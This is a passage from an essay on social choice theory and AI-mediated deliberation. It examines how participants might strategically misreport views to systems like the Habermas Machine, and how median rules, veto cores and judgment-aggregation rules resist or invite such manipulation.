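Critiques give participants another chance to influence both the list and their own predicted rankings, this time after reading a statement. Tessler and colleagues measured how much the machine responded to these critiques. They used a text-embedding model, which represents a text's meaning as numbers, to place opinions and statements on a scale from disagreement to agreement. They then described each statement's position as a weighted average of the opinions in its group. The minority made up 29 per cent of a divided group on average, and its weight rose from 0.29 in the initial statements to 0.36 in the revised ones.

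According to the researchers, the initial statement appeals to the majority, the minority objects, and the revision moves towards the objectors. They say this protects dissenters, and it does, but it also suggests that people can gain by objecting. A resident who mostly likes the initial statement but wants it to move closer to her view has a reason to write as if she rejected it.

If a statement's position is something like an average, a participant can also gain by exaggerating. Suppose four residents are at 2, 4, 6 and 8 on a scale from 0 to 10, and a fifth is at 6.5. With equal weights and honest submissions, the statement ends up at 5.3. If the fifth resident writes as though she were at 10, it ends up at 6.0, closer to her real position. The experiments do not establish that this would work, because they compared different groups of presumably sincere people and did not test how changing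 one person's text affects the statement.

### What the designers say about sincerity

The designers have since discussed this problem in *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?*, which acknowledges that the system assumes sincere input and that strategic misrepresentation could produce statements that miss the true common ground. The designers are unsure how serious this is, noting that strategic voting sometimes encourages people to build coalitions and that the system's complexity makes the effects hard to predict. They also think people might learn to manipulate the machine by using it repeatedly.

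They call for red teaming, in which testers deliberately try to exploit a system, and for research into what rational strategic behaviour would look like here and how likely it is. Their suggested remedies include detecting insincere submissions and designing the aggregation on the assumption that people will be strategic. Detection looks less promising, at least for a single text, because a well-made false submission reads like a sincere one.

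They also propose using the machine in stages for large groups. A thousand residents could sit at 100 virtual tables of ten, with the machine finding common ground at each table, then among clusters of ten tables, and then among the ten clusters. A resident who slanted her submission would have a good chance of moving her table's statement, but that statement would be one of ten in its cluster. The proposal doesn't remove the incentive to misreport, but it probably weakens it for someone acting alone.

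### Designs that return a set of statements

Other researchers have kept the generator, predictor and voting rule but changed the goal. *Generative Social Choice* (Fish, Gölz and colleagues, 2023) returns several statements, so that groups who disagree can each have one. Blair and Larson go furthest and apply social choice to each token as the model writes.

Their process uses two kinds of query to a language model. A discriminative query asks how much a given participant would like a given statement. A generative query asks for the statement that would best satisfy a given set of participants, by a measure that can favour either the whole set or a narrow part of it. Fish and colleagues prove that if the model answers both kinds perfectly, the slate is representative, meaning that n participants can be assigned to the k statements in blocs of about n/k without leaving any group underserved.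 A group is underserved if it has at least n/k members, who all fall short of some level of satisfaction with their assigned statements but would all reach that level with a single other statement.

A pilot on abortion policy used the opinions of 100 US residents to produce a slate of five statements. Each person in a new sample of 100 was then assigned to one of the statements, and 84 felt that it captured their view "excellently" or "exceptionally".

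This process requires participants to write answers to set questions and rate example statements. PROSE, the system presented in *Generative Social Choice: The Next Generation* (Boehmer, Fish and Procaccia, 2025), needs only some unstructured text about each person and a limit on the total length of the slate. The paper also drops the assumption that the model answers perfectly. If the predictor misjudges satisfaction by at most β levels, and the generator by at most δ, the guarantee weakens by at most 2β + δ levels.

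In both formal models, participants have preferences but make no choices. The theory is about how well an algorithm can serve those preferences if it can query them, so strategic submissions cannot arise. Treating a lie as one more prediction error covered by β would not help much, because the bound concerns how well the slate represents groups and does not limit what a liar can gain. Someone who wants to shift the slate also has no reason to keep her exaggeration below β.

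The tests of PROSE could not have revealed strategic behaviour either. Three of the four datasets consisted of medicine reviews that patients had posted online for other purposes, and a language model judged the slates in their place.

### The proportional veto core

Chooi and colleagues return to a single statement but question the voting rule. The Schulze method lets a slight majority override everyone else, which they consider wrong for a system that claims to find common ground. They imagine a generator that writes 99 versions of a neutral summary and one statement that insults a minority. If a slight majority prefers the insult, the Schulze method picks it. Because the method is independent of clones, the 99 neutral versions count for no more than one would.

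Chooi and colleagues propose choosing the winner from the proportional veto core, an idea from the economist Hervé Moulin. A group with 30 per cent of the participants can block a statement if its members all prefer more than 70 per cent of the alternatives to it. Larger groups have to agree on a smaller share of the alternatives. The core consists of the statements that no group can block. Since there may be infinitely many possible statements, they measure a share of the alternatives by how often a fixed generator would produce a statement from it, and allow a small tolerance ε.

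Their algorithm draws a large number of statements from the generator. It then repeatedly picks a participant at random, asks for her least favourite of the remaining statements, and deletes it, until one statement is left. Participants don't write opinions or rank the statements. If finding the worst of many statements is too hard, they can make a series of choices between two instead.

However, for a tolerance of 0.1 and a 5 per cent chance of failure, the formula in their proof requires about 10,800 statements and almost as many deletions. No group of residents would read that much, so in practice a predictor would have to answer for them, and they would again be submitting text. The experiments used samples of only 20 statements and 20 simulated voters, but a rule that always picks from the core of the sample still came much closer to the ideal than the Schulze method did. On abortion,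 the average tolerance needed to count the winner as common ground was 0.0008 for that rule and 0.0108 for Schulze.

In the model, participants answer truthfully, but they do not always have reason to. Suppose three statements are left, and Ann ranks them A, B, C while Ben ranks them B, A, C. The algorithm picks Ann to make the first deletion. If she truthfully deletes C and Ben comes next, he deletes A, and B wins. If she deletes B instead, Ben deletes C, and A wins. If the algorithm happens to pick Ann for both deletions, A wins either way. So Ann does better to delete B, her second choice, than C, her last.

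The veto core also makes the source of the statements more important. Under the Schulze method, a participant gains little by adding copies of her favourite statement. Under the veto core, a group's power to block a statement depends on the share of alternatives it prefers to that statement, and each copy changes that share. Chooi and colleagues avoid the problem in theory by fixing the generator's distribution in advance. In their experiments, however, they drew one statement from each simulated voter's point of view. If a town did the same with real residents, each resident would influence the set of alternatives and therefore which statements the others could block.

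## Medians: when preferences over statements lie on a scale

The Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem assumes that participants might rank the possible statements in any order, which is unlikely in practice. Someone who likes "the council should bring in a charge but exempt care workers" will rarely hate "the council should introduce a charge, with exemptions for care workers". Five statements can be ranked in 120 ways, and many of those rankings would make little sense given what the statements say.

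However, removing implausible orderings does not by itself make a non-dictatorial strategyproof rule possible. Assuming that people like close paraphrases about equally is a form of continuity, and Barberà and Peleg proved that the impossibility still holds under that assumption. Whether such a rule exists also does not depend on how many orderings one removes, as some of the cases in a survey by Elkind, Lackner and Peters (2022), *Preference Restrictions in Computational Social Choice*, show. Suppose that five statements lie on a circle, and that each person ranks them in order around it, starting from her favourite and going either clockwise or anticlockwise. Only 10 orderings are left, but every strategyproof rule that can return all five statements is still dictatorial.

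Now suppose instead that one of the five statements is a compromise that everybody ranks first or second, and that people can rank the others in any order. This leaves 48 possible orderings, yet a simple rule is strategyproof without being dictatorial. It chooses any statement that more than half of the participants rank first, and the compromise if there is no such statement. If no statement has a majority, a participant whose favourite isn't the compromise gets her second choice, and she can't get her favourite chosen by ranking another statement first. If a statement other than her favourite has a majority, that majority doesn't include her, so she can't change the result by misreporting her preferences.

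### Single-peaked preferences

The most famous restriction that helps is requiring preferences to be single-peaked. The statements lie on a scale, and each participant has a favourite position, her peak, and likes statements less and less as they move away from it in either direction. Someone whose peak is a charge of £5 may rank £4 and £9 in either order, but she must prefer £7 to £9. Elkind and colleagues remark that it would be surprising if a politician whose favourite income tax rate was 20 per cent had 70 per cent as his second choice and 40 per cent as his third.

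Equivalently, of any three statements on the scale, nobody ranks the middle one last. With five statements on a given scale, 16 of the 120 possible orderings meet this condition.

The impossibility proofs rely on orderings that fail this condition. In the two-voter case, Ann ranked A, C, B and Ben ranked B, C, A, and the argument against returning C began by changing Ann's ballot to A, B, C. If C lies between A and B, that ballot puts the middle statement last. Nobody could sincerely submit it, so the argument fails at its first step and a strategyproof rule can return C, the compromise.

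### Why exaggeration fails under the median

Suppose five residents have their peaks at 0.1, 0.3, 0.4, 0.8 and 0.9, on a scale from no charge (0) to the highest charge under discussion (1). If the rule returns the mean of the reported positions, honest reports lead to 0.5. The resident at 0.8 can move the mean to 0.54, which she prefers, by reporting 1.0.

The median of the same positions is 0.4. If the resident at 0.8 reports 1.0, two positions still lie above 0.4 and two below it, so the median stays the same. She can move it only by reporting a position below 0.4, which lowers it, to 0.3 at the lowest, and leaves her worse off. Similarly, the resident at 0.3 can move the median only by reporting a position above 0.4, which raises it further from 0.3. The resident at 0.4 already has the outcome she wants.

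The argument works for any odd number of participants. If a participant's peak is above or below the median, misreporting can only leave the median where it is or move it further from that peak. Since this holds whatever the others report, reporting one's true peak is a dominant strategy. Groups can't gain by misreporting together either, because with preferences of this kind any strategyproof rule also resists manipulation by groups.

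*On strategy-proofness and single peakedness* (Moulin, 1980) describes a family of rules that includes the ordinary median. A rule is anonymous if it makes no difference who submitted which peak, and efficient if it never returns an outcome when everybody prefers another. Every strategyproof rule with both properties takes the median of the n participants' ballots and n − 1 fixed ballots chosen by the designer. Later authors call the fixed ballots phantom voters.

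With five residents there are four phantoms. Two at each end of the scale cancel out, so the rule returns the ordinary median of the residents' peaks, while four at the bottom make it return the lowest peak. By placing the phantoms, the designer chooses the outcome for each way the group could split between the two ends of the scale, and strategyproofness then determines the outcome in every other case.

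This freedom matters for consensus statements. If three residents want no charge (0) and two want the highest charge (1), the ordinary median is 0 and the minority gets nothing, which is the kind of result Chooi and colleagues disliked in the Schulze method. With phantoms at 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, the outcome is 0.4, the same as the mean. *New Characterizations of Strategy-Proofness under Single-Peakedness* (2021) credits Freeman and colleagues with a proof that evenly spaced phantoms give the only strategyproof rule that is anonymous, continuous and proportional. A rule is proportional if, whenever everyone wants either 0 or 1, the outcome equals the share of people who want 1.

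With evenly spaced phantoms, people also don't need to exaggerate to reach the outcome that exaggeration produces under the mean. If each of the five residents exaggerates as far as it helps them under the mean, the two at the top report 1, the other three report 0, and the mean settles at 0.4. With the evenly spaced phantoms, honest reports from the same residents give 0.4.

Border and Jordan (1983), in *Straightforward Elections, Unanimity and Phantom Voters*, call these rules "uncompromising" because a participant on one side of the outcome can't change it by moving further away. They also prove that a strategyproof rule on the scale can't be differentiable unless it is constant or dictatorial. An aggregator whose statement shifts smoothly as each person's position shifts is therefore open to manipulation. This would apply to the Habermas Machine if its statements are roughly weighted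 averages of opinions, as Tessler and colleagues describe them.

### An aggregator built on the median

It is easy to imagine an aggregator that uses a median. A language model reads each submission and places it on the scale, ordinary software takes the median, and a language model writes the statement for that position:

statement = w(median(r(t₁), …, r(tₙ)))

Here r is the reader, w is the writer and t₁ is the first participant's text. The median can also include phantoms. This is still a game form with far more than three possible outcomes, and nobody is a dictator. But if preferences are single-peaked along the scale, each participant has a dominant strategy, which is to submit a text that the reader places at her own peak. The theorem doesn't rule this out because it assumes that participants could have any preference ordering, and this design only has to handle single-peaked ones.

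Taking the median makes truthfulness a dominant strategy only if several conditions hold. The most easily overlooked is that the organisers must fix the scale before the submissions arrive, rather than let the software find the scale that best fits what people wrote. Penn, Patty and Gailmard (2011) prove in *Manipulation and Single‐Peakedness* that when a group's preferences are single-peaked on some scale that the rule does not specify in advance, no non-dictatorial rule makes truthfulness a dominant strategy for everyone.

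For example, suppose five residents rank no charge (N), a moderate charge (M) and a full charge (F). Two rank them N, M, F, two rank them M, N, F, and one ranks them F, M, N. All five rankings are single-peaked on the scale N–M–F, where the median peak is M. Suppose one of the two residents who want no charge falsely submits N, F, M. The scales N–M–F and M–N–F then each fit four of the five rankings. If the software settles on M–N–F, the peaks in order are M, M, N, N, F, and the median is N. She gets her favourite because her false ranking changed which option is in the middle of the scale, even though she still reported N as her first choice.

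In *Deliberation, Single-Peakedness, and the Possibility of Meaningful Democracy*, List, Luskin and colleagues (2013) point out that such manipulations require a departure from single-peaked preferences, so they don't contradict Moulin's theorem. That is true, but a resident can still write a text that expresses a ranking that isn't single-peaked. If the scale N–M–F had been in place from the start, her lie would have had no effect, because the reader would have put her at N whether or not she lied.

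Choosing the scale gives the organisers considerable power. If it runs from no charge to a high charge, a resident who thinks the real problem is the buses has no position on it, and the reader would have to invent one for her. Deriving the scale from a separate sample of residents, whose positions don't count towards the median, is a partial remedy. Those residents could still try to influence the scale, but no one's text would both help set the scale and count as a vote for a position on it.

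The reader also has to let people choose where on the scale they are placed. Suppose the resident at 0.3 writes politely about the advantages of a charge before explaining her doubts, and the reader places her at 0.5. The median moves from 0.4 to 0.5, which is worse for her. If she had written more bluntly, the reader might have placed her at 0.3, and the median would have stayed at 0.4.

If she anticipates the mistake and writes the blunter text, she fits the definition of a manipulator, since she submits what somebody with a lower peak would sincerely have written. But she deceives nobody about what she wants, because the system records her true position, whereas it would have recorded a false one if she had written naturally.

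The simplest way to deal with misreadings is to show participants where the reader has placed them and let them correct it. In the Habermas Machine, letting people correct their predicted rankings would make it easier to submit false ones. With a median, they have no reason to enter a false position, because none does better than the true one. But the reader needs to judge each text separately. If it reads all of them in one prompt, a resident might be able to change where it places her neighbours, and correcting her own position would not undo that.

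Finally, the model must write statements that residents would place in the right order, with the one for 0.6 further along the scale than the one for 0.4. The statement must also depend only on the median position. Adding the most persuasive reasons from the submissions would make it less dull, but participants who care which reasons appear would again have something to gain from slanting what they write. Any reasons would have to come from elsewhere, such as a briefing that the organisers prepared beforehand.

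Gaps in the positions the writer can express cause a subtler problem. Weymark (2011) proves in *A unified approach to strategy-proofness for single-peaked preferences* that a strategyproof rule can rely on the peaks alone only if its possible outcomes form an unbroken stretch of the scale. Suppose the model can write statements proposing no charge, a £5 charge or a £15 charge, and a resident would ideally like £9. The £5 statement is closer, but she may think £5 is too small to reduce traffic and prefer £15. A reader that records "£9" and rounds it to £5 would then get her preference wrong. Asking which of the available positions she likes best would solve this, but it would reveal the candidates to participants.

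### Statements that differ in several ways

Most statements differ in more than one respect. For example, a charge has a size and a list of exemptions, and a resident can have a view on each. The obvious way to extend the median rule is to take the median in each dimension separately.

This works if preferences are separable, meaning that what a participant likes best in one dimension doesn't depend on the outcome in the others. Border and Jordan prove that, for separable, single-peaked preferences, every strategyproof rule that returns the participants' ideal point whenever they all share one is a combination of separate rules, one for each dimension. The size of the charge then depends only on the sizes people want, and the exemptions only on the exemptions they want. Elkind and colleagues credit Barberà, Gul and Stacchetti with introducing single-peaked preferences in several dimensions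 in 1993, for alternatives that form a complete grid. For statements, a complete grid means that the model must be able to write every combination of positions, including ones that no participant proposed.

Separability is a strong assumption about policies. Suppose three residents have to settle a charge in pounds and the number of groups to exempt from it. One wants £6 with two exempt groups, another wants £8 with nine, and the third wants £2 with four. The medians are £6 and four groups. The third resident can't get the charge down, but she feels that a higher charge calls for more exemptions. If x is the charge and y the number of exempt groups, let her satisfaction be

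−(x − 2)² − (y − 4)² + (x − 2)(y − 4)

The final term makes her preferences non-separable. With a charge of £6, her satisfaction is −16 if four groups are exempt and −12 if six are. So she falsely claims to want six. The median of two, six and nine is six, which she prefers to the four that an honest report would have produced.

Her preference is ordinary. Residents write things like "If it has to be £6, more people should be exempt", and a free-text submission is a good place to do so. But Border and Jordan show that once preferences of this quadratic form may be non-separable, as hers are, only dictatorial rules are strategyproof and respect unanimity. According to the working-paper version, Border and Jordan (1981), the interactions between dimensions need not be large. Zhou's later theorem, from *Impossibility of Strategy-Proof Mechanisms in Economies with Pure Public Goods* (1991), allows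 any continuous and convex preferences. Border and Jordan's result is harder to dismiss as the product of strange tastes, because quadratic preferences are a much narrower class.

Even with separable preferences, taking medians dimension by dimension can produce an outcome that everyone dislikes. For example, three residents might disagree about how to spend the revenue from the charge. One wants to spend £1 million only on buses, another £1 million only on cycle lanes, and the third £1 million only on a park-and-ride. For each project, two residents want to spend nothing, so all three medians are zero. If we measure each resident's dissatisfaction by adding up the squared differences (in millions) from what she wants, it is 1. Spending a third of a million on each project would reduce it to two-thirds for all three.

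Evenly spaced phantoms fix this example, since the rule then returns a third of a million pounds for each project, but they don't fix the general problem. If each resident wants £600,000 for her own project and £400,000 for each of the others, the two phantoms lie on either side of all the ideals and don't affect the median. The rule returns £400,000 per project, although everybody would prefer about £467,000. The geometric median, which is the point with the smallest total distance to everyone's ideal, would give the better outcome, but it can't be split into one-dimensional rules and so can't be strategyproof for all separable preferences. On a single scale, strategyproofness and efficiency don't conflict in this way, because any outcome between the lowest and the highest peak is efficient.

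### Trees and circles

Some sets of statements form a tree rather than a line or a grid. Suppose the vaguest statement is only that the town should reduce traffic in its centre. Others specify a method, such as a charge, bus lanes or closing streets, and each method has milder and more drastic versions. Each method is then a branch, and the branches meet at the vague statement. A resident who wants a steep charge may prefer a small charge to the vague statement, and the vague statement to one that commits the town to bus lanes.

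If everyone's preferences fall off along the branches like this, they are single-peaked on the tree, and strategyproof rules without a dictator exist. Elkind and colleagues report that Danilov characterised these rules in 1994 as suitably defined medians of real and phantom peaks. With an odd number of participants and no phantoms, the rule returns the statement that beats every other in a majority vote, which always exists on a tree. That statement names a method only if more than half of the residents have their peaks on the same branch. Otherwise the rule returns the vague statement, which is safe from manipulation but of little use to the council.

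The median's protection against misreporting does not carry over to options that lie on a circle, such as the time of day at which a weekly street closure should begin, where midnight is next to both 11 p.m. and 1 a.m. On a line, a participant who moves the median by misreporting can only move it away from her preferred point. On a circle, an outcome that moves far enough away from her comes back round on the other side. Elkind and colleagues cite a 2002 result by Schummer and Vohra that strategyproofness on a circle leads to dictatorship, even if everyone simply prefers points that are closer to her own along the circle.

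### How well real preferences fit

The best evidence on whether people's preferences over policies are single-peaked comes from Deliberative Polls, in which a random sample of the public answers a questionnaire, receives balanced briefing material, spends a weekend discussing the issues in small groups and questioning experts, and then answers the questionnaire again. List and colleagues analysed nine of these polls, covering 13 issues in the United States, Britain and Australia. For each issue, they looked for the left-to-right order of the options that fitted the most participants, and recorded the share whose rankings were single-peaked on it.

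Averaged over the 13 issues, the share was 0.51 before deliberation and 0.61 afterwards, a rise of 0.101. It differed according to how much attention the issue had already received:

| Prior public attention | Issues | Average share before | Average share after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low (electricity policies, sharing of local tax revenue) | 7 | 0.49 | 0.63 |
| Moderate (goals for electricity supply) | 3 | 0.31 | 0.42 |
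| High (British monarchy, Australian head of state, an airport) | 3 | 0.75 | 0.74 |

The figures for the high-attention issues are less impressive than they look because those issues had only three options each. With three options, some order always fits at least two-thirds of people if nobody is indifferent between options. With four options, the minimum is one-third. The largest rise, from 0.52 to 0.80, was on whether towns around New Haven should share their property-tax revenue, where the options ran naturally from full local control to compulsory sharing.

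Deliberation had this effect without making people agree. On average, first choices became slightly more dispersed, but participants came to share an idea of what the disagreement was about. The effect was largest among those who knew the most about the issue at the end of the weekend. On the ten issues with enough knowledge questions, the share rose by an average of 0.147 among the more knowledgeable half and 0.052 among the less knowledgeable half.

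This is encouraging for a median aggregator, but less so for one modelled on the Habermas Machine, whose participants never talk to one another. The best-fitting order also changed during deliberation on eight of the 13 issues, so organisers who had fixed the scale from the first questionnaire would often have chosen one that people no longer used by the end of the weekend. They would do better to choose it after the discussion and before anyone writes a submission.

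The median is still useful if four people in ten don't fit the scale. A participant whose own preferences are single-peaked still has a dominant strategy, because the argument for the median doesn't depend on what the others want. Only people whose preferences don't fit the scale may gain by misreporting. Suppose the resident at 0.9 in the earlier example thinks that a half-hearted charge is worse than almost none. The median is 0.4, and by reporting 0 she can bring it down to 0.3, which she prefers. How much damage such people do depends on how many there are and whether they know roughly where the median will fall.

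But Deliberative Polls ask about short options that the organisers wrote, while an aggregator returns whole paragraphs, which differ in tone, clarity and length as well as in position. If the middle of three statements is badly written, people on both sides may rank it last, and then their preferences over the texts will not be single-peaked even if their views on the policy are. To check this, one could take rankings like those that participants gave in the Habermas Machine experiments and calculate the same share that List and colleagues used. The median design is less exposed to this problem than a vote between finished texts, because its writer produces only the statement for the winning position.

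Adding dimensions lets more voters' preferences count as single-peaked, but it doesn't help much. Elkind and colleagues report that Sui and co-authors found pairs of scales on which 47 to 65 per cent of voters in real elections had two-dimensional single-peaked preferences. The definition in that work is weak because it constrains only pairs of alternatives in which one lies between the other and the voter's favourite on both scales. The voter must then rank the one in between higher, but many pairs are not related in that way. Elkind and colleagues prove that any set of rankings of up to four alternatives fits two suitably chosen scales, and any set of rankings of up to 16 alternatives fits three. The Habermas Machine drafts 16 candidates at a time, so finding that preferences over them were single-peaked in three dimensions would not rule out any rankings.

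## Statements made of several claims

A list of claims often describes a statement more naturally than a position on a scale does. The town's statement might recommend a charge, an exemption for care workers and more evening buses. Each claim is either in the statement or not, so ten possible claims give 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible statements.

An aggregator can decide each claim in a statement separately. The organisers list the claims beforehand. A language model reads each submission and records a yes or no for every claim. Ordinary software then keeps the claims with a majority of yeses, and a language model puts them into prose. Few people will mention all ten claims unprompted, so the system has to ask them about the rest and, as with the median, let them correct its readings.

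### Deciding each claim by majority

Suppose that whether a resident wants a claim in the statement doesn't depend on which other claims are in it. Her answer about evening buses affects only whether that claim is included, and a yes never makes its inclusion less likely. Answering truthfully on every claim is therefore a dominant strategy.

*Group Manipulation in Judgment Aggregation* (Botan, Novaro and Endriss, 2016) explains why this doesn't contradict the Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem. Claim-by-claim voting amounts to a series of elections with two alternatives each, and the theorem needs at least three. If the statement is treated as a whole, there are 1,024 outcomes and no dictator, but the theorem requires that people be able to rank the outcomes in any order, and valuing each claim separately rules out most orders. For example, two claims make four possible statements, which can be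 ranked in 24 ways, but only eight of those rankings value the claims separately.

*Voting by Committees* (Barberà, Sonnenschein and Zhou, 1991) describes a family of rules with this property, which includes majority voting. For each claim, the designer decides which groups of participants are sufficient to include it. The only requirement is that a sufficient group stays sufficient when more people join it. The organisers could require two-thirds support for the charge but only one-third for an exemption, or give one resident a veto over a claim about her own street. If participants may have any preferences that value the claims separately, these are the only strategyproof rules that can return every combination of claims.

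All this assumes that nobody can influence the list. *An Introductory Course to Judgment Aggregation* (2016) notes that the theory takes the list as given, and that merging several issues into one is a separate form of manipulation. Suppose that of seven residents, two want only the charge, two want only a car-free high street, two want both and one wants neither. If they vote on the proposals separately, each passes by four to three. But if the system compiles its list from the submissions, the resident who wants neither could write about the two proposals as a single scheme. If the model then lists them as one claim, only two residents support it, and both proposals fail.

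### When the claims are logically connected

Let p be the claim that a charge would reduce traffic, and q the claim that the buses could carry everyone who stops driving. Three residents judge these claims and their conjunction as follows:

| | p | q | p and q |
|---|---|---|---|
| First resident | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Second resident | Yes | No | No |
| Third resident | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

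The majority views contradict each other even though each resident's views are consistent, a result known as the discursive paradox. A model instructed to put these results into prose would have to write a contradictory statement or overrule one of the majorities, and it could write fluently enough that no one would notice a majority had been overruled.

One remedy is to vote only on the premises, p and q, and infer the conclusion. In this case the statement includes all three claims. But the second resident rejects the conclusion, and she can defeat it by denying p, even though she believes it, which leaves p with one supporter out of three. The third resident could do the same by denying q. The other remedy is to vote only on the conclusion. Nobody who cares about the conclusion can then gain by lying, but the statement omits any view on traffic or buses.

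Dietrich and List (2007), in *Strategy-proof judgment aggregation*, proved that the problem is general. They call a rule non-manipulable if a participant who disagrees with the collective answer on some claim can never bring it into line with her own by giving false answers. Their theorem is about rules that meet three further conditions:

- The rule accepts any answers that are complete and consistent.
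- The collective answers are always complete and consistent too.
- The rule can both accept and reject every claim that logic alone does not settle.

If the claims are connected closely enough, every non-manipulable rule that meets these conditions is a dictatorship. "Closely enough" means that a chain of implications leads from any claim or its negation to any other, where each step may use other claims on the list as assumptions.

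The theorem does not apply to the three claims in the table because they are not connected closely enough. For these claims, a rule that accepts a claim if everybody accepts it and otherwise rejects it is non-manipulable and has no dictator. The theorem does apply if the residents also judge a recommendation, "the council should introduce a charge", and the link "it should do so if and only if p and q are both true". Suppose two residents deny both p and q. One wants the charge anyway and so rejects the link, while the other accepts the link and opposes the charge. None of the four claims has unanimous support, so the unanimity rule rejects them all. But if p and q are false and there should be no charge, the link is true, so the rule's judgments contradict each other.

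This contradiction arises only if we read the link as a claim about the actual situation alone. Someone who writes "we should do this only if the buses can cope" may also be making a claim about what would be right if the facts were different. Dietrich and List note that their impossibility result does not apply to lists of premises and a conclusion if we read the link that way.

They also show why inconsistent majorities are so hard to repair. A rule that accepts any complete and consistent answers is non-manipulable exactly when the collective answer on each claim depends only on people's answers to that claim, and additional support never hurts the claim. Claim-by-claim majority meets both requirements. A rule that looked at other claims to remove a contradiction would violate the first requirement, and so give somebody an opportunity to manipulate it.

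### Reasons and conclusions

Dietrich and List define non-manipulability without mentioning preferences. It concerns whether people have opportunities to bring the collective answers closer to their own, whether or not they would want to. Strategyproofness concerns incentives, so it depends on which statements people prefer. The two coincide if each participant always prefers a statement that matches their own answers on every claim where the alternative does, and on at least one more.

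People do not always want a group to say what they believe. Dietrich and List give the example of an oil company's owner who believes that carbon emissions cause global warming, but will pay higher taxes if the group says so. Likewise, a shopkeeper who believes that a charge would reduce traffic might deny it for fear of losing customers. She has a reason to lie even in a majority vote on that one claim. If the organisers instead asked which claims she wants in the statement, she could answer honestly, but the statement would no longer report what residents believe.

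When a statement consists of premises and a conclusion, whether people can gain by misreporting their views depends on which of these they care about. Dietrich and List call participants reason-oriented if they care only that the collective answers on the premises match their own, and outcome-oriented if they care only about the conclusion. Voting on the premises is strategyproof for reason-oriented people. Outcome-oriented people do best to affirm every premise if they accept the conclusion and deny every premise if they reject it. If everyone votes this way, voting on the premises produces the same conclusion as voting on the conclusion directly.

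It also produces a misleading statement. If the three residents in the table are outcome-oriented, the second and third deny both p and q. The statement then rejects both premises, although two of the three residents believe each of them. This may be worse than the wrong recommendation, since a consensus statement is meant to report what people think.

Dietrich and List treat the kind of preference that a given setting brings out as an empirical question. A consensus exercise about a live local issue probably attracts mostly outcome-oriented people, though this is a judgment not based on evidence. Someone who spends an evening writing about a charge usually wants the council to introduce it or drop it. Participants are also usually asked for a conclusion, as in "should we lower the voting age to 16?" Reasons may matter more when no decision depends on the statement, or when the statement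 will set a precedent.

### Leaving claims out

One of the ways Dietrich and List give to avoid their impossibility result suits consensus statements unusually well, because a consensus statement doesn't have to take a position on everything. It is a rule that accepts a claim if a large enough majority supports it, rejects the claim if an equally large majority opposes it, and otherwise leaves it out, so it gives up completeness. The rule is non-manipulable, and its results are always consistent if the threshold is high enough.

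With 100 residents and the three claims in the table, the threshold is 67. An inconsistent result would need 67 votes each for p, for q and against "p and q", or 201 in total. Each resident can consistently cast at most two of these three votes, so there are at most 200. Adding the recommendation and its link to the premises raises the threshold to 76. If the recommendation rested on eight premises instead of two, the threshold would be 91. As an argument gains premises, the rule comes closer to requiring unanimity, and the statement becomes more likely to leave out the question the council asked.

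Majority voting on connected claims can also work if the residents see the issue in a similar way. Suppose they can stand in a line so that, for every claim, everyone who accepts it is on one side of everyone who rejects it. With an odd number of residents, the person in the middle is in every majority, so the majority views are consistent if hers are. The residents in the table can't form such a line. Only the first accepts "p and q", so she would have to stand at one end. The person next to her would then reject a claim, either p or q, that she and the person at the other end both accept. Discussion may produce this kind of order, but organisers can't prevent someone from submitting answers that don't fit it.

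A limited budget can also connect claims. Suppose it will pay for more buses or new cycle lanes, but not both. The statement can then support buses, cycle lanes or neither. Even residents who value the two projects separately can rank these three options in any order, so the Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem applies in full. For example, one resident would like both projects but prefers the buses, a second wants the cycle lanes and a third wants neither. If each votes for their favourite option and a project needs two votes, nothing passes. The first resident does better to vote for the cycle lanes, which then pass. If the budget covered both projects, she could honestly vote for both.

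In a similar example in *Voting by Committees under Constraints*, Barberà, Massó and Neme (2005) require all three votes. They prove that ruling out combinations of claims makes nearly every non-dictatorial rule manipulable if people can have any preferences that value the claims separately. Manipulation is easier to avoid if the value of a statement is the sum of the values of its claims, though this depends on which combinations are impossible. The problem may also affect only some of the claims. For example, if the budget limits only buses and cycle lanes, the group can still decide separately what time the charge should start each morning.

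### Package deals

Even when two claims are not logically or financially connected, a person's view of one can depend on whether the other passes. Suppose a resident writes "I accept the charge only if there are more evening buses". She should answer yes to the charge if she expects the claim about buses to pass, and no otherwise. She has stated her condition clearly, but a rule that takes only a yes or no on each claim cannot use it.

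The organisers could add the package, "a charge together with more evening buses", to the list. But this claim combines two others, so the majorities may again contradict one another. If the organisers instead let people rank all the combinations in any order, the original theorem applies.

This is a serious limitation because compromise largely consists of such packages, in which people accept something they dislike in return for something they want. A rule that decides each claim separately is safe from individual manipulation partly because it ignores these trades.

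One alternative is to let each participant list all the combinations she would accept and then choose the combination closest to everyone's lists. Everaere, Konieczny and Marquis (2007), in *The Strategy-Proofness Landscape of Merging*, show how this can go wrong when three friends plan a holiday. Marie would accept a long holiday with both seaside and mountains, a short one in the mountains, or staying at home. Alain would accept a long holiday at the seaside only or a short one in the mountains, and Pierre would accept a long holiday at the seaside only or staying at home. For each plan, the rule adds up how many features would have to change to satisfy each person. Three plans tie for the lowest total, including the long holiday at the seaside only, which Marie would not accept. That plan ties only because it is one change away from the long holiday with both, which is on her list. If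 she leaves the holiday with both off her list, the seaside-only plan no longer ties, and she would accept either of the two plans that remain.

Rules designed to share concessions fairly have a related problem. *Egalitarian Judgment Aggregation* (2021) shows that no strategyproof rule can always make the least satisfied participant as satisfied as possible, or always keep participants' satisfaction as equal as possible. Suppose Ann wants claims A and B but not C or D, and Ben wants none of the four. If satisfaction is the number of claims on which a participant gets their way, the fairest statement contains only A or only B, and a fixed tie-break picks A. If Ann pretends to want all four, the fairest statement contains two claims, and the same tie-break picks A and B, which is exactly what she wants.

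Even when everyone values the claims separately, groups can gain by making deals. Botan and colleagues give an example with five people and three claims, which could be exemptions from the charge for care workers, tradespeople and night-shift workers. Three of the people each support a different pair of exemptions, and the other two people oppose all three exemptions. Each exemption has two supporters and fails. If the first three people agree to vote for every exemption, each one passes by three to two, and each of those three people gets her way on two claims instead of one.

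Botan and colleagues prove that under majority voting no pair of people can both gain in this way, and that larger deals are fragile, because each member does even better if she breaks her promise and votes against the exemption she dislikes while the others keep theirs. Participants in the Habermas Machine never talk to one another, so they would also find it hard to make such a deal. In a council chamber, though, people might well call the same deal a compromise. Keeping participants apart prevents them from negotiating packages that the rule cannot produce, as well as from colluding.

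### Degrees of belief

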